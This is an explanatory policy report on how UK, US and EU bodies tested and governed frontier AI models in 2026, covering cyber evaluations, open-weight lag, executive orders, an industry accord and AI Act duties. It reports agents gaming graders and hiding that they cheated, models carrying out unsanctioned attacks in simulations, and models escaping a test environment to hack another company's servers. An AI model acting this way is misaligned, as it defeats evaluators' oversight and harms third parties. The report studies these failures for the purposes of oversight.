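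Safeguards had improved for some models, but AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested.

### Cyber results in 2026

AISI summarises progress in cyber with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. It measures a task's length by estimating how long a human expert would take. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models over time.

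In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026 it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth a year. Leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Data on software tasks from METR, a research non-profit, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

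Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend by a wide margin. AISI could not say by how much, because its tasks had become too easy. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt.

The size of the jump also depends on AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, which it sets so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. In July 2026 it reported that raising such limits changes both the ability it measures and how fast the frontier appears to move. The doubling time is therefore best read as a measure of progress under fixed and rather tight conditions that an attacker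 with a large budget would not face.

The ranges, where AISI allows 100 million tokens, are closer to a real attack. This table shows results on "The Last Ones" for four models, including two checkpoints of Mythos Preview.

| Model | Released or announced | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | None; 16 of 32 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10; 22 steps on average |
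| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Not separately announced | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 |

The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower", a range that includes industrial control systems, in three of ten attempts. No model had done so before. The first checkpoint got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

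AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's first results only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. AISI's ranges have no defenders or security tools that respond to attacks, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI plans to use ranges with active defences, partly because undefended ones will soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models.

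In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the answer by a route the testers did not intend may get credit for a skill it has not shown. Cheating can therefore make models look stronger than they are, whereas most of the other known flaws, such as tight limits and basic tools, make them look weaker.

More recent work has examined how models tend to behave as well as their capabilities. In September AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than previous OpenAI models did.

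### How far open-weight models lag behind

Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it in private. The lag between the best closed models and the open-weight models that match them is therefore the time defenders have to prepare. AISI's Trends Report used other organisations' data on general ability and estimated the lag at four to eight months. In July 2026, AISI published its own measurement of the lag in cyber capabilities.

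AISI matched each open model with closed models that performed about as well, and compared their release dates. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, did about as well on the short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On the ranges, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The short tasks provide stronger evidence than the ranges because AISI used 70 short tasks and only a few ranges.

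Safeguards barely slowed the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, and AISI asked again. Price was no obstacle either. A full run on a range cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

These comparisons did not show whether open models would soon match the advance that Mythos Preview made in April. Results from Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, gave a partial answer later in July. AISI and its American counterpart tested it together before Moonshot released the weights, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents their joint findings. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones"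 once in ten attempts. Anthropic had announced the first model to complete it little more than three months earlier.

The gap was much wider on a harder test of 41 tasks that required models to exploit software flaws. The leading American models achieved a full exploit in 20 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 achieved none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A single number of months can't describe the gap well, because open models may be close behind in attacking neglected networks, where known weaknesses are enough, but still far behind in turning flaws into working attacks.

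### Proposals for best practice

On 12 October 2026 AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the challenges AISI sees emerging for frontier developers, the technical practices they most urgently need, and how it will develop those practices with industry and others. Companies are not required to follow its proposals. AISI will also take part in separate work on containing incidents that involve AI agents, which Narayan announced the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

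Seven weeks later, AISI's directors explained the urgency to Burnham in a briefing on the risks, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). As The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. They believed capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but stressed that they were highly uncertain.

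AISI is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and asked AI companies to work with the institute on the standards.

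## How does the US centre at NIST test frontier models?

Like AISI, the US centre needs developers' consent to test American models before release. Most of what outsiders know about its methods comes from its reports on Chinese open-weight models, which it can download without seeking consent.

### Three names

The US AI Safety Institute grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, its job was to develop tests, evaluations and guidelines, and its purpose was to advance the science of AI safety.

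Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that national security had long been used as a cover for censorship and regulation. The new mandate included tasks absent from NIST's earlier description of the institute, such as assessing foreign AI systems and guarding American companies against "burdensome" regulation abroad. The centre stayed inside NIST, kept testing models under voluntary agreements and gained no power over companies.

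Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the focus on vulnerabilities and model evaluation as a sign that the administration wanted both security and innovation. Later events partly support both views. The centre continued to test American models for dangerous abilities. It published two joint tests of American models with AISI in late 2024, but since September 2025 all the assessments of individual models in NIST's news list have been of Chinese models.

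The centre took its third name, CAISSI, in autumn 2026. NIST last edited its general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence*, on 30 September. The centre was using the new name by 16 October, when it issued guidance on incidents during AI training and testing, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. NIST replaced "AI" with "SI" in the centre's list of tasks but otherwise changed little. The list now refers only to "NIST staff" where the 2025 version named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner on standards.

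### The present mandate

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six tasks for the centre. It is to write guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, and assess American and foreign systems. It must also look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' models, coordinate with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies, and represent American interests abroad. The last task includes ensuring American "dominance" of international standards, which is an awkward goal for a body that also assesses foreign systems.

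The evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". NIST does not define "demonstrable", but the examples suggest risks that a tester can show directly, such as a model writing a working exploit. AISI's work on political persuasion and emotional dependence would fit this focus less easily. Loss of human control is a less clear case, because it is not among the examples but the October guidance is about agents that take significant actions without being instructed to.

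At a briefing in March 2026, NIST described the centre's priorities in more commercial terms: the spread of AI through the American economy, foreign adoption of American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. NIST did not list testing models for dangerous abilities by name, though such testing could serve several of these aims.

In November 2026 the centre published draft guidelines on how to measure uplift, which it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Comments are open until 22 February 2027.

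### Agreements with developers

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024. Each company's memorandum set out how the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to work closely with AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

On 5 May 2026 the centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre can evaluate models before release, assess them again afterwards and do other research with the companies. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements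 allow testing in classified settings, although the centre's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations. The classified review under Executive Order 14409 is a separate process.

By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Its published reports cover only a small part of that work. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so a company that receives a worrying result can choose whether to fix the problem. The announcement sets no minimum time for testing before a release. A minimum would be useful because a test that ends the day before a launch leaves little time to change the model.

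"Reduced safeguards" can also mean several things. When the centre compared American models with a Chinese one in July 2026, it switched off the American companies' system-level safeguards, such as separate filters that block requests. It left on the model-level safeguards, which are the refusals a model learns in training, so even these scores may understate a model's ability.

The centre relies on the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs, for expertise it lacks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members in November 2024 as the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security (including CISA), and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

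Besides the cyber, biological and chemical risks in the centre's mandate, TRAINS covers nuclear and radiological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Its members develop tests, assess risks together and run red-teaming exercises, in which they attack a system to find its weaknesses. They include the Energy Department, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons, a field in which NIST, as a measurement agency, has little experience.

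### Money and staff

For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ, a budget-tracking service. Some members of Congress later described the $10 million as "allocated" in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), but the original wording set only a maximum. The centre also had a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. IFP, a think tank, counts half of the loan towards 2026 and puts the centre's operating budget at about $15 million.

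The administration asked for much more for fiscal year 2027. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports an increase from $11 million to $28 million, while IFP gives $27 million for the same request. The difference is probably due to inflation. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists $16.1 million of new money for AI and a separate adjustment of $0.9 million, which IFP seems to have left out. AI was the only NIST programme for which the administration sought an increase. It wanted to cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $844 million to $729 million.

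The House and Senate were still working on the 2027 budget in June 2026. Proposals to enlarge it far exceed the administration's request, and one congressman proposed $100 million but later withdrew the amendment, FedScoop reported.

The budget submission lists 93 positions for all of NIST's AI work in 2026 and includes a request for 34 more. The centre has only some of the 93, since the Information Technology Laboratory also works on AI. IFP puts the cost of each technical employee at about $350,000 a year, including overheads. As a rough upper estimate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people at that rate if the centre spent nothing on computing or contractors.

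### How the centre compares Chinese and American models

The centre downloads the weights of Chinese open-weight models and runs them on cloud servers it controls, using the settings each developer recommends. To check for mistakes, it first reproduces some of the developer's published scores. It accesses American models through the companies' own online services. It runs agent tests on AISI's Inspect software and applies the same limits to how much text each model can process.

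The tests include public sets of science and mathematics questions, but the harder ones involve software. In PortBench, which the centre built and keeps private, a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives the model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model earns credit for each step towards taking control of the program.

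The centre combines the results with item response theory, a method from the study of human exams. The method estimates each model's ability, θ, and each task's difficulty, δ, from the full table of successes and failures. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The centre reports a model's ability on a scale similar to chess ratings. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and each extra 400 points multiplies its odds of success by ten. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the Chinese model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time.

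The centre expresses the gap in months by finding an American model with similar ability and comparing release dates. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

| Chinese model | Published | Capability against US models | Cost against US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | One US model 35% cheaper on average |
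| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on cyber and software agent tasks | Not compared |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Level with a six-month-old model overall and a five-month-old one in cyber | Not compared |
| Kimi K3 (cyber only, with AISI) | July 2026 | 17 of 32 steps on "The Last Ones", against 28.5 for the best US models | Not compared |

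In NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the centre matched the model with Opus 4.6 in cyber, as AISI did on its short cyber tasks. That makes the gap a little over four months, so the cyber figure for GLM-5.2 is rounded up.

The gap varies widely by subject. On one set of mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, which is too close to the maximum for such a test to separate the best models. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 78% for GPT-5.5 and 80% for Claude Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, it scored 21%, against 57% for Mythos Preview.

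The centre's summaries can also be less precise than its tables. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* calls the model only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. The two models tied at 40% on one cyber benchmark, but Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% on the other, compared with 36.7% for DeepSeek V3.1.

In September 2025 the centre reported that an American model could match DeepSeek's best model for 35% less on average. By May 2026 it had found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on most benchmarks, though its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model that met the centre's criteria for similar price and performance, so the comparison is weak evidence about American models in general. It also counts only tasks that both models solved and uses the developers' list prices, which can change.

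The centre also measures political bias and adoption. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* states that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, and were more vulnerable to jailbreaks and hijacking. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. The model had low adoption, and a month after release it had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point.

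### Disputes over the comparisons

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, whereas the centre's put it eight months behind. The centre attributes the difference to the choice of benchmarks. It had committed to its tests before seeing any results, and two of them were not public, so developers had less chance to train on the questions. Both are good reasons to prefer the centre's estimate.

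But the estimate depends on a few tests. V4 Pro roughly matched Opus 4.6 in science and slightly beat it in mathematics. It fell well behind on PortBench, the abstract reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 and a set of hacking challenges. Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench or ARC-AGI-2 with the same questions, and the centre estimated the hacking score from a subset of the tasks.

The fall in the estimated gap from eight months in May to six in July is also not reliable evidence that China is catching up, because the centre changed the tests in its overall comparison. For GLM-5.2, it left out ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas, and added ExploitBench. Results can differ even on the same test. The centre reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench on 17 July, with a margin of 0.9 points, and its joint assessment with AISI gave 24% six days later.

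Political claims about the centre's results have gone further than its measurements. When the first DeepSeek report came out, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The report showed that American models were more capable, but a benchmark cannot show that a company would be unwise to use a cheaper model that is good enough for its purposes. The later reports are more restrained, and the centre reported that DeepSeek had become cheaper even though this did not suit Lutnick's argument.

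### Agents that cheat

AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and cheating has affected the US centre's tests too. In late 2025 the centre built an AI tool to search the records of its past evaluations for cheating. NIST defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it. Under this definition, a model can cheat without breaking an explicit rule or knowing that it is doing anything wrong.

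The centre divides cheating into two types. In "solution contamination", the model finds information that gives the answer away. Some agents searched the internet for walkthroughs of hacking challenges, and others looked up newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair. In "grader gaming", the model satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task. For instance, agents switched off the checks in a coding test, or crashed a server by flooding it with traffic when the task was to exploit a particular flaw.

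Successful cheating was rare on most tests. The centre found it in 0.3% of the records for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and in a similarly small share of those for a coding benchmark. It found cheating in 4.8% of the records for its internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit known software flaws. These figures are lower bounds, because the search tool may have missed cases.

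Even 4.8% matters when models have similar scores. In the centre's table for Kimi K2 Thinking, Opus 4 scored 66.7% on CVE-Bench and GPT-5 scored 65.6%, so a little cheating by either could have reversed their order. It could not plausibly explain their lead over DeepSeek R1, which scored 26.7%. Cheating also makes comparisons unfair, because a model that does the task as intended scores lower than an equally able one that takes the shortcut.

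Other testers have found larger effects. NIST cites Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, which caught agents looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked the website that hosted many of the answers, performance fell by about 15%. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic wrote tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, and some leading models cheated on most of them. More capable models generally cheated more often, so the problem may grow as models improve.

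In AISI's July 2026 research, models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked and often did not mention it in their written reasoning, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. The US centre recommends that testers use AI tools to help read the records of each run, close loopholes, state the rules clearly in the prompt, and agree for each benchmark on what agents may do, such as whether they can use the internet. Its own reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 give the limits on text and the software used, but not how many successes involved cheating.

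## What do the US pre-release review and company audits add?

CAISSI already had agreements with five developers to test their models before release when the Trump administration added two more checks in 2026. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, invites developers to let national-security agencies review their models' hacking abilities. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, six companies promised to monitor their own models and hire outside auditors. Neither document places a legal duty on the companies.

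The administration had considered a stricter, mandatory pre-release review. In early May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, there were reports of a planned executive order, prompted by Anthropic's Mythos model, that would require it.

### How the review under Executive Order 14409 works

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to set up the review. They had to consult NIST, among other bodies, but NIST is not named among the officials who advise on which models qualify. This division of labour is odd because NIST's own centre, CAISI, already tests models for cyber abilities.

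The agencies first had to build a classified benchmark of advanced cyber abilities. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, suggested in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that these abilities might include finding or exploiting software vulnerabilities at scale (Hickok, 2026). The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so they can withhold some.

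The Director of the NSA sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies while still working on it.

If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", who may get it weeks before the public does. For example, if a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 September, the government could have it from 2 August, and the public launch might follow in October. Because 30 days is the maximum, a developer that allowed three days would still comply with the order.

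The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. Early access is meant to let defenders, such as banks, find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers have an equally capable tool. Trump also used the order to tell CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury is to lead a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. But the order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

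Section 3 of the order ends with a clause ruling out any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The section also sets no score above which a developer must delay a release or repair a model. A very high score gives the government early access to a model and a say in who gets it first, but no power under the order to stop its launch.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, said the review could miss a dangerous model if developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to reveal the risk. It also warned that attackers could target federal systems that hold sensitive details of models.

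### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Two days later the White House confirmed this but would not disclose what the framework contains, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the White House also withheld the framework itself, which is unclassified.

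It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The second question matters to AISI, whose access to American models has already been interrupted once.

Google appears to be the only developer that has publicly confirmed taking part. On 30 September it announced Gemini 4 Argon and released it only to vetted cybersecurity experts. It said it was voluntarily giving the US government early access, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* links this to the government's voluntary pre-release access process. Google has not said what the government found or whether the model counts as covered. OpenAI and Anthropic may also have used the process,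 but there is no public record that either did.

### Is it a licensing system in practice?

The doubts about the word "voluntary" come mainly from events in June and July, before the framework existed. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to briefly suspend public access. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, after telling the government who was taking part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch until the government asked for a limited one. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

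The Center for American Progress sets out this sequence in most detail in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The left-leaning think tank concedes that no single step creates a licence, but argues that a company that has seen the government take a competitor's product off the market will not treat the next request as optional. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026), calling the order a de facto "involuntary" preapproval regime. The journalist Timothy B. Lee had wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic, but in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) he took the limits on GPT-5.6 as evidence of a wider policy.

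The Center for American Progress also worries that a president could abuse secret rules, for example by approving one company's model and holding back a competitor's, or by giving one political party early access before an election. These cases are hypothetical, and the think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

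The order rules out licensing, but that clause covers only "this section". Just Security, a legal forum, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit without authority from Congress, which the order does not invoke, and that the courts would quickly stop an attempt. This is probably right about the order, but the Commerce Department used a separate power against Anthropic, so the government did not need section 3 to remove a model from public use.

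Developers sometimes want a staged release themselves. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a small number of trusted organisations, and Google described its limited release of Argon as a safety measure. In July Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed that developers share models for review up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and perhaps later as a requirement, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. OpenAI was less willing, and said of its June arrangement that it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports.

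The GPT-5.6 case is good evidence that the government could delay a launch by asking, at least while the action against Anthropic was recent. It is weaker evidence about the framework, which came later. There is no public case of a developer declining the review and releasing a covered model anyway, so outsiders don't know how the government would respond. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. That seems more accurate than "licensing", since an ordinary licensing system has published criteria that an applicant can try to meet.

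### Secrecy and accountability

There are good reasons to classify the benchmark. Hickok, who criticises the order, accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Secrecy also keeps the questions out of training data, as it does for CAISSI's private PortBench.

Hickok objects that the public can see little else. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Researchers and smaller companies cannot learn where the threshold lies or whether the NSA applies it consistently. Even a developer's own staff may not know how their model scored if they lack security clearance. She contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where the government publishes at least some criteria and outsiders can eventually examine the records.

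The case for secrecy is strong for the test questions and reasonable for the exact threshold. It is much weaker for the framework, which the White House did not classify. An attacker would learn little if the government published how long reviews last, how it chooses trusted partners and how a developer can dispute a result. AISI has taken a middle course, withholding the details of dangerous tasks but publishing scores for named models.

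Hickok also feared that secrecy would spread to CAISSI, citing news reports that the administration had asked it to stop publishing its assessments. CAISSI published two more in July, both of Chinese models, so any such request did not end publication altogether.

### The White House Accord

The Accord deals with the companies' own controls. Trump signed it, along with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISSI, did not sign.

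The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four commitments, which the Accord calls layers of controls and audits:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The areas include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must ensure that models do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways".
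2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

The Accord covers more risks than the executive order, which covers only cyber abilities. The Accord also applies during training, when a model can already cause harm inside or outside the company. In July, for example, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of a test environment and hacked into another company's servers. A review shortly before release would come too late to prevent such a case.

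The Accord, however, gives the government no access to models. An auditor can confirm that a company's monitoring works as designed without checking whether the design is good enough or testing the model for dangerous abilities. The results go to the company's board, and none of the four commitments requires the company to publish them or send them to the government.

It is unclear how much will change, because the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, told AP that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law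 over time.

### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The other members are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

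Trump told the Force to coordinate federal work on AI and deal with companies, consumers and other groups. He gave it no stated role in enforcing the Accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, pointed to finance as an example to follow because regulators there developed risk models with the industry. The comparison is limited because financial regulators can punish a bank that ignores the result.

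The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when members of the Force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

| What each company is to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own model-safety team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
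| Bring minimum standards for the controls into effect | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These dates make it possible to check whether the companies have started, which was not possible with the September text. But the companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish, and they promised only to "aim" for the board meeting, in the White House wording quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

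The schedule is also awkward, because each company is to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due. It may therefore have to agree on the scope of the audit before it has decided what the auditor should check. The board committee could then meet on the day the standards take effect, when there would be little evidence of whether they work.

### Who counts as an independent auditor

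Nobody accredits the auditors, and the Accord neither names a common government-appointed auditor nor sets a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Avani Desai, the head of the assessment firm Schellman, considers this a critical gap. She writes in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that two companies could meet the same commitment through audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is judging, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Customers could then mistake a narrow favourable report for approval of the whole system.

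Desai has a commercial interest in this argument, because Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from a rule that favoured accredited auditors. Such a rule could also shut out research groups that know how to test models but have never sought accreditation. These are reasons for caution about the remedy, but the gap is real, since the third commitment doesn't define "independent". Desai also acknowledges that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

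The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* treats the same freedom as an advantage. The libertarian think tank argues that letting companies choose their auditors avoids the usual problems of government licensing and lets the rules adapt as the technology changes. That is a fair point against having the government approve every auditor, especially while methods are still immature. It does not count against the two simpler rules Desai proposes, which need no licensing and would require auditors to disclose other business with the company and state what they did not examine.

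The companies seem to recognise the problem. At the December meeting, they stressed the need for standards on auditing internal controls and agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026). This could produce standards quickly, but an association of AI developers would then shape the rules for checking its own members.

The Cato Institute suggests that the FTC might take enforcement action against a company that breaks a public promise. Ferguson's seat on the Super Intelligence Force makes this a little more plausible, but the promises are vague. The FTC could show fairly easily that a company had hired no auditor by 31 December, but it would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust". The minimum standards due in January could give it something more definite to enforce, if the companies publish them.

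## What can the EU AI Office require of developers?

Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to models without the developer's consent. The European Commission, to which the Office belongs, can also fine a company and order it to make a model safer or take it off the European market. The rules also apply to foreign companies that offer models in the EU. By early December, however, the Commission was known to have used only the mildest of its formal powers, requesting information.

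### Duties under Article 55

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, gives every provider of a general-purpose model some basic duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of the content used to train it. A provider is the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk, which Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises:

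- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, or red-teaming;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- document serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The systemic risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI escaping human control, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The American pre-release review, by contrast, covers only cyber abilities.

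A provider must notify the Commission once it knows that it is developing a model above 10²⁵ training operations, the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The Office should therefore learn of most frontier models before their release, but notification does not give it access to the models for testing. According to the Commission's published answers to common questions, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when the Commission considers designating a model below the threshold. The Commission could thus designate a fairly small model that works well as an agent.

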